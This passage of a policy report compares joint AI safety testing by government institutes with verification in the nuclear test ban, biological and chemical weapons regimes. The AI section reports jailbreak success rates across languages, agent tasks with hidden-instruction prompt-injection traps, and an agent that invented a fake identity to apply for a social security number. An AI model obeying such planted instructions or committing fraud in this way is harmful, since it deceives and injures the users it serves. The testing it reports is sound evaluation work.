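| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |

The difference in maths arose because the testers had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. They found these small technical differences by sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. Afterwards the largest gap was 1.6 points.

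The gap in reading comprehension scores came from different prompting rather than a mistake, so debugging could not remove it. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving its instructions, while the other two teams had used basic ones. If an agreement had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80, the American result would have triggered the requirement but the British result would not.

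### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

For the language test, the institutes questioned two published models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using nearly 700 prompts in most of them. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that native speakers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. In a separate run by Japan's institute, attempts to trick one of the models succeeded 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English.

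A third AI model also graded every answer, since people can't read millions of answers in a routine test. Its grades differed from the human ones in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu cases. On 800 Japanese answers from one set of prompts, the model accepted 59 of the 111 answers that people judged unacceptable, and rejected none that people had accepted. A fully automated test would therefore have reported fewer than half of the unacceptable answers. The people could see the model's grade while judging, which may have drawn them towards it, so the real gap could be larger.

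Some differences came from the law. One prompt was meant to make the models reproduce *The Waste Land* in breach of copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada, whose institute was judging the Cantonese answers. Canada's testers advised the network to consider such legal differences when choosing prompts.

This exercise gave each member a task that the others could not easily do. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages but needed Kenya to judge the Swahili answers and Canada to judge the Telugu ones. GPAI's members had complained of having no such role.

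### Agents and broken tests

The agent test used AI models that could act through tools such as email and web search. Singapore's part had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were requests to commit fraud, while others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a web page containing hidden instructions to send away the user's data. All the tools were simulated. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Two automated graders disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and language.

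An agent could fail a test by behaving dangerously or by using a tool badly on an innocent task, so a low pass rate did not always indicate dangerous behaviour. In Farsi, agents often started a harmful task but could not finish it, so inability could be mistaken for safety. Canada's testers expect these models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. Some agents recognised that they were in a simulation. One of them created a fake identity and used it to apply for a social security number, then warned the user to run such simulations responsibly.

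For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office gave two published models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and varied the test settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no extra successes, but making its choices more random clearly worsened one model's results.

Faults in the tests also affected the results. On the easier set of puzzles, the records showed signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A government reading only the final scores might have underestimated these models' hacking ability. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task can be solved and considering whether to exclude those that repeatedly break.

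Singapore's AI Safety Institute later ran a smaller test with a partner on whether AI agents leaked data during routine work. The institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* explains that the aim was to make the tasks and tools more realistic. Seismologists preparing to monitor a ban on nuclear tests also repeated exercises to correct the faults of earlier ones.

### How close this comes to verification

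Shared tests come closer to verification than reports of principles because another institute can repeat them and find mistakes. Singapore's maths score was wrong by more than six points, and the testers could show why. Nobody could check a government's statement that it uses data in ways consistent with human rights this way. An agreement that limited AI abilities would need testers who already knew which differences in results came from their own methods, so that they could recognise one that came from the model.

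The network has not yet settled how hard testers should try to bring out a model's abilities. According to its guide, scoring should always be the same, but instructions to the model may differ if the aim is to find the most it can do. Identical instructions make results easier to compare but may underestimate a model. Letting testers choose their own instructions reveals more, but the score then depends partly on their skill, and a government that wanted its own company's model to stay below a limit could make less effort. One remedy would be to let each side's testers try to get the highest score from the other side's model. Even then, only a high score would be conclusive, because a model might have an ability that the testers failed to bring out.

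The joint tests also have not dealt with an unwilling participant. Anyone could download most of the models, and the testers knew which models they had. An inspector would have to establish that the model on the test computer was the one the company used, and that the company had no stronger model elsewhere. The exercises contain no method for establishing either, or for estimating how much computing went into a model. Key AI companies have now committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). However, a company can choose what to show those evaluators.

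Secrecy about the tests may be the hardest problem. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency but would withhold test questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as methods that defeat safeguards, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models on the answers. These tests matter most for an agreement on dangerous AI, and a formal international standard could not include them either. Testers from rival countries would have to run them together in the same room, or each government would have to accept results it could not repeat.

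## The nuclear test ban and its scientific experts

Scientists from rival countries ran joint monitoring tests during the Cold War. Seismologists from more than fifty countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, spent twenty years designing a network to detect underground nuclear explosions, although their governments had not yet agreed to stop such explosions. Negotiators then wrote the network into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network is operating.

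### A group with a narrow task

Earthquakes and underground explosions both send waves through the Earth. Seismic stations record when the waves arrive and how strong they are, and analysts compare arrival times across several stations to work out where and when the event happened. Telling whether the event was an earthquake or a bomb is harder. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025) describes a 1958 conference of experts in Geneva, where Britain proposed a system of 160 to 170 control posts. The system would have left some events unidentified, and inspectors would have had to check them on the ground. Soviet experts expected about 20 such events a year, and American experts about 100.

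Console was an Italian member of the Group of Scientific Experts, which eventually took up the problem. After a similar meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would achieve nothing concrete. Sweden proposed a continuing group with a mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976 the negotiating forum that later became the Conference on Disarmament created the group.

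The group had to specify a worldwide network of stations, a way to send their data, and centres to process it. Its mandate covered detecting, locating and identifying seismic events, but in practice it worked mostly on detection and location. It had no authority to judge whether a country had broken a ban. Each government would draw its own conclusions from the same shared data, which the Conference on Disarmament (1984) said would assist states in their national verification.

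The government of any state in the conference could appoint a member, and other states could join by invitation. The group adopted its reports unanimously, which was easier because most of its members were seismologists who needed each other's data. In the 1980s the group divided its work among five study groups, each with two convenors. In three of them, one convenor came from a NATO member and the other from a Warsaw Pact member, such as West Germany and Czechoslovakia (Conference on Disarmament, 1986). Those three study groups had a chance to settle disagreements between the alliances before a draft reached the full group.

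### Politics in a technical group

The members could not keep politics out of their work altogether. *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), a confidential account for Canada's seismological service, describes long arguments about data centres. Several delegates said that one international centre was enough for scientific purposes. The Soviet delegate insisted on more than one, because one had to be in the Soviet Union. The Dutch delegate objected that this was a political requirement and outside the group's remit. After four drafts, the group recommended more than one centre for the sake of "a reliability acceptable to all".

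The need for consensus also led to cuts in the text. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun three-way talks on a test ban, and the Swedish experts decided not to press anything controversial. A section on estimating the power of explosions at American and Soviet test sites was dropped from the draft. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding an earlier limit on the size of tests, and the dispute was largely about such estimates.

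The three-way talks stopped in 1980, and in 1984 the Conference on Disarmament could not agree on a mandate for a committee on a test ban. The experts kept meeting, partly because their own mandate, renewed in August 1979, had no end date. By the summer of 1991 they had held 24 sessions under it, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). The conference had to approve each session, but it never had to debate the group's purpose again. Taking part was also politically easy, because a government could send a seismologist to Geneva without promising to stop testing.

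In 1986 some delegations argued that the group's work was "organically linked" with progress towards a treaty and should take account of the state of the talks. Others replied that the state of the talks lay outside the group's scientific responsibilities. The group recorded both opinions in its progress report and proposed dates for its next session.

### Three tests

The group began with small trials of data transmission in 1980 and 1981. It then ran three large tests, mostly using natural earthquakes.

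| | 1984 | 1991 | From 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
| Data exchanged | Measurements that analysts read from recordings | Measurements and sections of the recordings | Continuous recordings from primary stations, and others on request |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington, Canberra | One, in Arlington near Washington |
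| Length of the main run | Two months | 42 days of data | Five years |

In the 1984 test, most stations sent short messages over the network that weather services used to exchange forecasts and observations. The group's report to the Conference on Disarmament, *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), describes the failures. About a quarter of the data reached no centre. On average, 89% of the data from the northern hemisphere reached at least one centre, but only 44% of the data from the southern hemisphere did. One message arrived 24 times, and messages from Egypt could reach Washington only through Moscow. Australia and New Zealand had agreed in advance not to relay the seismic measurements between Melbourne and Wellington, in case they interfered with weather reports.

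The centres could request missing data again, but 58% of the data Stockholm received this way arrived too late to use. The three centres had received different data, so they produced different lists of events. The group concluded that stations needed modern digital equipment and that organisers needed at least six weeks, instead of two, to set up communications. It also wanted the centres to coordinate their requests.

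For the 1991 test, the group added sections of the recordings themselves, so that analysts at the centres could examine the shape of a wave instead of relying on someone else's measurements. Communications were much better, and a satellite link between Moscow and Washington opened a week after the test began. But all four centres reported only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins, and more than half of the reported signals could not be matched to any event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where the network picked up many quarry blasts, while coverage of Africa and South America remained thin.

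North and Stead recall in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that reconciling the four centres' results was very complex, and that one major conclusion was to have a single centre. Several delegates had made the same point in 1977. The compromise with the Soviet Union had therefore shaped the design for about fifteen years. It probably also kept the Soviet Union in the group, which would have been of little use without Soviet participation. North and Stead add that rapid political change after the 1991 test removed old objections to exchanging continuous recordings.

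The third test began full operation on 1 January 1995. At first the single centre published a reviewed list of events within 48 hours of the end of each day, with nine to twelve analysts working in shifts across the week. In May 1995 it lost a week of lists to a database failure. The schedule was hard to sustain, and from June 1996 the analysts worked five days a week and lists could take five days. Software found most events, but the analysts rejected about half of its suggestions and added roughly a tenth of the events in the final list. When two teams analysed the same data independently, their results differed mainly on the weakest events.

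The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) assessed the first eighteen months and judged that one centre could do the job. After twenty years, the experts had learned a great deal about lost and garbled messages, but the report still listed unfinished work, including ways to authenticate data, which would show whether anyone had altered a recording on its way to the centre.

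### From the experiment to the treaty

Negotiators developed the treaty's list of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations partly from the network already in use. By August 1996, 32 of the primary and 38 of the auxiliary stations were taking part in the third test. The group then moved the test network closer to the treaty's by dropping unlisted stations, many of them in North America, Europe and Australia, and encouraging more countries with listed stations to join. Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug (1996) record in *Status Report* that Norway's station on Spitsbergen became an auxiliary station on 1 October 1996.

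The treaty has three other monitoring networks, which detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material in the air. Their design follows the seismic model. Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary, considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies, largely because of the group's work (Ringdal, 1996). On 20 February 2000, a new international data centre in Vienna took over from the one in Arlington, which kept supplying it with software until 2002.

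The treaty separates measurement from judgement, as the group's mandate did. The Vienna centre calculates features of each event, such as its depth, and screens out events that look natural, but leaves governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Governments may also use their own satellites and other sources to request an inspection, as *Seismology and CTBT Verification* explains. The request would go to an executive council, which would have 51 members, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), and would need 30 votes to approve it. The council can't meet until the treaty enters into force, so for now nobody can order an inspection.

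### Working Groups A and B

Until the test ban treaty enters into force, a preparatory commission, which the signatory states created in 1996, builds and runs the monitoring system. According to the CTBTO Youth Group (2026), the commission's main tasks are to promote the treaty and get the verification system ready. All signatories have a seat in the commission's plenary, which normally decides by consensus. Two working groups, also open to all signatories, prepare its decisions. Working Group A handles the budget and administration. Working Group B handles verification, including the stations, the data centre and the methods for future inspections. The permanent staff, under an executive secretary, carry out what the plenary decides.

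Suppose specialists want to replace an ageing type of detector. Working Group B would consider whether the new one was better, and Working Group A would consider the cost. If the plenary approved the replacement, the staff would buy and install it. This division of labour spares seismologists from negotiating every country's contribution, but a sound technical proposal can fail in a discussion among people who do not fully understand what the system would lose without it.

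Working Group B inherited much of its leadership from the scientific experts. Dahlman chaired the expert group from 1983 and then led Working Group B from 1996 to 2006, according to the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO. Ringdal was the expert group's secretary for all twenty years and later became a task leader in Working Group B, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian institute he directed. This continuity preserved knowledge that could not be written down in manuals, but it made independent criticism harder. After leaving Working Group B, Dahlman oversaw a project to assess independently whether the system was ready. The expert group itself had recommended a better safeguard in 1996, which was for qualified people from outside the data centre to review its methods periodically.

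### Starting before there is a treaty

Other scientists have used the group as a precedent. *Process Toward a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* cites it in a call for early scientific work on nuclear disarmament. VERTIC (2019), a British organisation that studies verification, planned consultations in four regions on a similar group to work out how to check that states were dismantling their weapons.

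There is a good case for starting before a treaty is in force. In 1984 the network lost a quarter of its data, which was only embarrassing. The same loss during a treaty's first year would have caused serious trouble, since a silent station might have meant a bad telex line or a government with something to hide. Starting early also gave the group time to learn that one centre worked better than four. According to Basham, the Soviet Union proposed in 1977 that a full experiment should wait until a treaty had entered into force. If the other members had agreed and kept to this, the experiment would still not have taken place, because the test ban treaty is not yet in force. The work went ahead instead, and the monitoring system recorded all six of the nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

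However, the seismologists had an unusually manageable problem. By 1969, Console recounts, leading specialists from ten countries had agreed that stations could easily detect explosions of ten kilotons or more anywhere in the world. Explosions below one kiloton were difficult to detect, especially if a country muffled them. The group therefore already knew what to measure and could debate equipment and procedures. A state also can't stop seismic waves at its border. Training a large AI model produces heat and uses a lot of electricity, but neither shows what the computers are calculating. Talks on verifying the biological weapons ban, which had no comparable signal to rely on, collapsed in 2001.

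Earthquakes also helped by giving the group thousands of events to practise on. Seismologists wanted the data for their own research too, and North and Stead report that the group's third test markedly improved two of the main international earthquake catalogues. An AI company has much less to gain from sharing details of its training runs, and its competitors might gain a lot. An AI group could practise on runs that companies had declared, but this would reveal little about its chances of finding an undeclared one.

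Twenty years would also be far too long for an AI group, because AI would change in that time, whereas seismic waves did not change between 1976 and 1996. The group would have to repeat its trials as the seismologists did, but work faster.

Governments may stay out of a treaty even if its monitoring system works. ENN's *Seismology in the service of peace* notes that the test ban treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states that had nuclear reactors in 1996 ratify it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when some senators still doubted that the system could detect very small tests, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A government that doesn't want an agreement can also use technical work to delay one, by sending scientists to meetings for years and presenting this as progress. The seismologists met for almost eighteen years before formal treaty negotiations began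 in 1994. A firm date for the first joint trial would make such delay easier to see, because a government that was stalling would have to supply data or visibly stay away.

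## The Biological Weapons Convention and its verification groups

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans states from making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no staff to check compliance. It has a four-person support unit in Geneva, whereas chemical weapons are covered by an international inspectorate. The BWC's parties have tried three times to add verification through working groups. Experts studied possible methods in 1992 and 1993. Negotiators then spent more than six years on an inspection treaty, which the United States rejected in 2001. A working group that first met in 2023 has agreed that another working group should study verification, but has agreed on little else about it.

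### A ban that depends on purpose

The convention has no list of forbidden germs. A state may keep any germ or toxin for a peaceful or protective purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose, a rule specialists call the general purpose criterion. This extends the ban to undiscovered germs, but it makes inspection very hard, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

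A state that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an inquiry. The parties have also promised to exchange yearly reports on matters such as laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many states don't send them, and nobody checks the ones that are sent. The weakness of these arrangements was obvious by 1992, when President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged that the Soviet Union had kept a biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

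### VEREX and its 21 measures

In 1991 the parties set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine verification "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Any party could send experts, and the group met four times in Geneva under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) describes its work.

At the first session the experts listed 21 measures that delegations had suggested, without judging whether any were useful. Twelve could work from outside a site, such as declarations by governments, satellite images, and monitoring of scientific publications. Nine required people or instruments on the site, for interviews, sampling, checks of equipment and accounts, or medical examinations. At the second session a rapporteur described each measure, the state of its technology and how it might work with others. At the third, the experts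 evaluated each one against six criteria:

- how much information it gives, and how good that information is
- whether it can distinguish forbidden from permitted activity
- whether it can settle doubts about a state's compliance
- what technology, materials, staff and equipment it needs
- its financial, legal, safety and organisational consequences
- its effect on research, industry and commercial secrets

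The first three criteria mostly concern effectiveness, and the others concern cost and side effects. Satellites did badly on effectiveness because microbiological work has no distinctive outward signs. Samples taken outside a fence would seldom contain anything relevant, and the risk of false results could be very high. Declarations would need little equipment and give inspectors a baseline, but a state was unlikely to declare a forbidden activity. Declarations could still expose cheating indirectly if other evidence revealed a site the state had left out.

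The experts concluded that no single measure could show whether a state was breaking the convention. They then tested five combinations to see whether measures used together achieved more than the sum of their separate effects. One combined declarations, shared information, satellite images and visual inspection. Some combinations improved the chance of telling forbidden work from permitted work, but others added new limitations. Rapporteurs most often named declarations as useful to combine with other measures, and among on-site measures they most often named inspections.

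This was useful groundwork, but VEREX had no mandate to propose a verification system. Many of the measures also required agreed lists of germs and quantities, which the experts found difficult to draw up, and this basic problem remained unsolved.

### The Ad Hoc Group and its draft protocol

VEREX's mandate allowed a majority of the parties to call a conference to examine its report, so no single government could block discussion of it. The conference met in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding agreement. The group began work in January 1995, again with Tóth as chair. Its mandate covered definitions, confidence-building measures, measures to promote compliance, and peaceful cooperation under Article X of the convention, which gives parties a right to exchange biological equipment, materials and knowledge.

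Tóth assigned subjects to coordinators called friends of the chair. Each was a diplomat or expert from a delegation who ran the meetings on a subject, collected proposals and turned them into draft text. The Ad Hoc Group had 38 new working papers before it at its March 1997 session (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). That summer the friends' drafts became parts of a single "rolling text", with square brackets around disputed words.

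This method let specialists work on inspections without waiting for those arguing about trade. But a friend of the chair could not offer a concession on trade to win one on inspections, and the hardest disputes stayed in the text as bracketed passages. In spring 2001 Tóth issued a complete text of about 200 pages that included his own compromises.

Under this draft protocol, states would have declared their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other sites, such as vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, and could also have investigated a suspicious site or an alleged attack. The design followed VEREX in combining declarations with on-site work.

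On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the protocol and that no redrafting would fix it. His main objection was that it would not catch cheats, because a government could use an undeclared site or explain away whatever inspectors found at a declared one. Supporters of the protocol, including America's European allies, replied that random visits would make it risky to hide weapons work in a legitimate plant, that investigations could reach undeclared sites, and that nobody had promised certain detection. VEREX's findings partly support both sides. The American government was right that the protocol could not prove compliance, but rejecting it left the parties with even less information.

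The United States also feared that visits would expose drug companies' secrets and its own biological defence work. The protocol's supporters answered that a host could limit what visitors saw, as hosts of chemical inspections already did. Trial inspections during VEREX gave this some support. The Netherlands and Canada held one at a large vaccine plant, Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and all three countries reported that access had not compromised commercial secrets. However, these were friendly exercises at sites that had agreed to take part, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the inspectors came from a rival state.

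American officials also objected that states seeking weapons would use the protocol to undermine export controls on sensitive biological equipment. The United States and other exporters coordinate these controls informally through the Australia Group. Defenders of the chair's text pointed out that it left export decisions to each government. The American worry had some basis, though, because several developing countries had spent years demanding an end to the Australia Group.

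The Ad Hoc Group ended its August session without agreeing even on a report of it. In December the United States asked the convention's review conference, which normally meets every five years, to end the group's mandate, and the conference suspended its own work for a year. No later conference has ended the mandate, so the group still formally exists.

### Seven subjects in one package

The review conference of 2022 returned to verification by creating the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. It is open to all parties, decides by consensus and had 60 days for substantive meetings between 2023 and 2026. Its seven subjects are:

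- international cooperation and assistance
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national laws and other measures to apply the convention
- help for states exposed to a biological attack
- organisation, institutions and finance

Friends of the chair again prepared the first texts. The seven subjects came to include a wide range of measures. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated in October, recommends codes of conduct for scientists, a network to write free teaching materials on biological security, and three more staff for the support unit.

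The draft recommends a further working group on verification, which would meet for perhaps 20 days a year to study declarations, on-site and off-site methods, and investigations. It notes that combining measures could improve the chance of credible evidence, as VEREX had concluded 32 years earlier. The draft also proposes trial inspections with industry. The new group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner.

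The working group also had to design two permanent mechanisms, one of which would review science. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, describes a reporting committee of up to 25 experts and a larger review group. Temporary groups could study particular topics. Delegates have long agreed that the experts should act as individuals, but they have not agreed on what should happen if one hides a conflict of interest.

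The other mechanism would pay for cooperation, such as laboratory training and disease surveillance. In the October draft, a steering group of 20 states chooses projects for a voluntary fund, and a member whose country has applied should stay out of that discussion. The annual meeting of all parties then approves the projects as a single package, so a state that objects to one laboratory project might delay all the others.

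### How consensus delayed the package

The conference had urged the group to finish before the end of 2025. By the end of its December session that year, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft, according to CBW Events (2025). The share agreed at least informally reached 75% in February 2026 and 93.5% in August. These percentages overstate the progress, because the remaining text contains the hardest disputes. All agreement is also provisional, so if the whole report fails, no state has to stand by any paragraph it accepted.

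CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that on the first day in August, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, asked delegates to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks, but they reopened the first one. Meyer told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody," and later sent them home early.

Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and thinks a few delegations are holding up a package that most states support. The same reports show that the United States also objected often. It opposed a reference to fair geographical and gender representation among the science experts, and resisted letting donors other than the convention's parties pay into the cooperation fund. Limiting donors to parties would exclude the European Union, and the Netherlands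 warned that it would then be unlikely to contribute separately.

Trade is the hardest issue connecting the groups' subjects. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, while exporters want to keep the final decision. This dispute is also part of the debate on verification. The United States wanted verification to cover only the convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Other states wanted it to cover cooperation under Article X as well, so that rich countries would also have to show that they were meeting their obligations.

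Some delegations also insist that the two mechanisms, one for cooperation and one for science, have equal prominence. Delegates have reordered paragraphs to make the two texts match. As a result, slow progress on the cooperation fund can delay a science committee that nearly everyone wants.

Ethics and education are part of the same package. In February, delegates accepted a paragraph encouraging national education about the convention, but it will lapse if they can't agree on trade. In August, the United States proposed deleting a sentence welcoming the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary model for scientists' codes of conduct. Iran wanted only to "take note" of the guidelines, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

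Long negotiations also lose expertise. Outside organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advice works before the 2022 conference, but by February 2026 only a handful of those diplomats were still taking part. When Meyer divided the August talks into parallel small groups, they moved faster, but delegations with only one person available could not follow every group.

### The position in December 2026

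The group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and the group had five days to finish its work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that the convention still had no permanent science body, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). In September, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) doubted that the group had made enough progress to finish on time.

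Even if delegates agree, the 2027 review conference must still adopt their recommendations. If they fail, Guthrie expects many states to refuse another four years of meetings. Some delegates have already wondered whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no cooperation clause for states to bargain over.

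### Which causes of failure an AI agreement would share

Biological verification would have been hard even without diplomats' objections, because the same technology can serve peaceful or military purposes. An AI agreement would share this problem only in part. If it limited the amount of computing used in training, inspectors would have to measure that amount but not judge the developer's purpose. A very large data centre is also easier to find than a small laboratory. But if the agreement banned certain research, or certain uses of a permitted model, inspectors would again have to judge intentions.

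Commercial secrecy would probably be a bigger obstacle to inspections for AI than for biology. A visitor to a vaccine plant might learn part of a process, but someone who copied a finished AI model would have most of the product. Governments that use the same models for defence would also have reasons to keep inspectors out. Trial inspections are a sensible way to test whether these fears are justified, and AI companies could host them before formal talks began, as the vaccine plant did.

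States would also be tempted to link subjects. Countries without advanced chips could reasonably demand access to them in return for accepting inspections, just as poorer parties to the BWC demand equipment and training. Separating the subjects would let an education programme start while governments argued about inspections. But it would also reduce the poorer countries' bargaining power, and they might then refuse to discuss verification at all.

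The veto is the easiest of the four causes to remove on paper, since an AI agreement could provide for majority votes. Majority voting would probably have given the BWC a science committee by now, but it would not have saved the protocol in 2001. The other states could have adopted the text without the United States, but inspections would then have missed the world's largest biotechnology industry. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if the United States or China stayed out.

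## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its groups on science, ethics and education

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. Unlike the biological convention, it has inspectors, who have legal powers and a regular budget. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention from The Hague, has dealt with verification, ethics and education at the same time. Temporary groups of experts review the inspectors' methods, chemists from outside the organisation wrote a set of ethical guidelines, and a permanent board advises on education. The advice on verification has led to some visible changes, but there is much less evidence that the guidelines or the teaching have changed what chemists do.

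### Who inspects, who judges and who advises

The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon and factories use to make plastics. States must declare plants that handle scheduled chemicals above certain amounts, and many plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. The secretariat's inspectors visit some of the declared plants to check the declarations. The secretariat also tests outside laboratories twice a year, and a laboratory must score highly in three consecutive tests before it can analyse samples for the OPCW.

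A state that suspects another of breaking the convention can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, the council would have to vote in favour before an inspection could begin.

Syria's case shows how the organs divide the work. In April 2020, secretariat investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. The executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons. When Syria did not comply, the conference of the parties suspended its voting rights in April 2021. The OPCW restored those rights in July 2026, after a change of government in Damascus (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).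 The organisation's scientific advisers offered to help with new missions to Syria in 2025, on questions such as which detectors to use in the field and how to destroy small quantities of chemicals (OPCW, 2025).

These advisers sit on the Scientific Advisory Board, which has 25 members from 25 states, each serving up to two consecutive three-year terms. According to the OPCW's *The Scientific Advisory Board*, the board exists so that the director-general can give specialised advice to the conference, the council and individual states. Its advice therefore reaches governments mainly through the director-general, who can add an opinion on what to do and what it would cost.

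### How a temporary working group starts and ends

A board of 25 people who cover all of chemistry can't study every subject closely, so the director-general may set up temporary working groups in consultation with the board. The director-general writes each group's terms of reference with its chair. According to Hotchkiss and Clapham, who work at the OPCW, the groups combine board members with outside experts and often last two years. The group on verification had three years, however, and the group on AI had one.

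The group finishes by adopting a report, which the board considers. The director-general then replies in a paper to the executive council, accepting or rejecting the advice and proposing action. The secretariat can carry out some recommendations itself, but others need a decision by states.

The groups cost little, but their funding is not guaranteed. The regular budget pays for travel to the board's annual session. Under a conference decision reproduced in the OPCW's *科学咨询委员会* (2004), the board's other meetings should cost the organisation nothing, but states can contribute to a trust fund to cover them. In August 2015 the fund held only about 25,000 euros, too little for many meetings in The Hague, and had received no new money for a year.

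### The group on verification

The director-general asked for a study of verification in 2012, and the group first met in March 2013. The OPCW's *Verification* (2015) lists its 19 members, eight of whom sat on the board. Others came from the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, the test ban organisation, government laboratories and the chemical industry. The group met six times and had six questions to answer:

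- which methods from other treaties the OPCW could use
- how to help states find all the plants they should declare
- how states should declare complex mixtures of organic chemicals
- how to make the best use of sampling and analysis
- which new technologies could help
- how the secretariat could keep up with science

To answer the first two questions, the members listened to nuclear inspectors and interviewed OPCW staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency combined declarations, inspection results and public information to assess each country's nuclear programme and decide where to look. At the OPCW, different units held different parts of the information and seldom analysed them together. More fundamentally, the group found that routine inspections could check whether a declaration was correct but not whether it was complete.

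Some of the gaps were innocent. States disagreed about whether they had to declare plants whose products were mixtures or were made by living cells, so some left out kinds of plants that others declared. The group wanted a single rule that applied regardless of purity. It also wanted states to exempt plants of little concern, such as soap makers, and to examine more closely small plants that make powerful opioids or toxins for medicine, because their output could fall below the thresholds.

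The laboratory tests had a similar weakness, since a laboratory could pass all of them and still be poorly prepared for a real attack. All 37 tests held by then had used scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, in concentrations high enough for a full analysis. When the OPCW supported a United Nations investigation in Syria in 2013, the laboratories received far more samples than in a test and had to report quickly. Future cases might also involve unscheduled chemicals or trace amounts.

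### What happened to the 18 recommendations

The group adopted its report on 7 May 2015, and the board endorsed it in June. The director-general accepted it on 28 August in the OPCW's *The Impact of Developments in Science and Technology* (2015), a paper for the executive council that sets out a plan for each of the 18 recommendations.

| Recommendations | Who mainly had to act | Plan in August 2015 |
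|---|---|---|
| 1–3: analyse all information together, use public sources, improve the information system | Secretariat | More staff and software; independent review of the system in 2016 |
| 4: approve remote monitoring equipment | Executive council | Decision on a secretariat proposal |
| 5: use satellite images to plan special missions | Secretariat | More training; possible exercise in 2017 |
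| 6: visit the national offices that prepare declarations | Secretariat, then council | Trial visits to willing states |
| 7 and 12: learn from the missions in Syria | Secretariat | Independent review in 2016 |
| 8: declare plants whatever the purity of their product | States | Guidance from the secretariat |
| 9–10: concentrate on the plants that matter most | States and council | Talks on exemptions and thresholds |
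| 11, 13 and 14: strengthen the laboratories | Secretariat | A fifth chemist; optional test samples with traces and toxins |
| 15: add chemicals to the reference database | Executive council | Decisions on regular proposals |
| 16–18: follow new instruments, chemical forensics and science generally | Secretariat and board | Forensics workshop in 2016; reports to the next review conference |

On 5 October, the day before the council met, the board's chair, Timperley, presented recommendations 4, 9, 10 and 15 to delegates who dealt with the chemical industry (*Recommendations on verification from the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB)*, 2015). The group had finished its report five months earlier.

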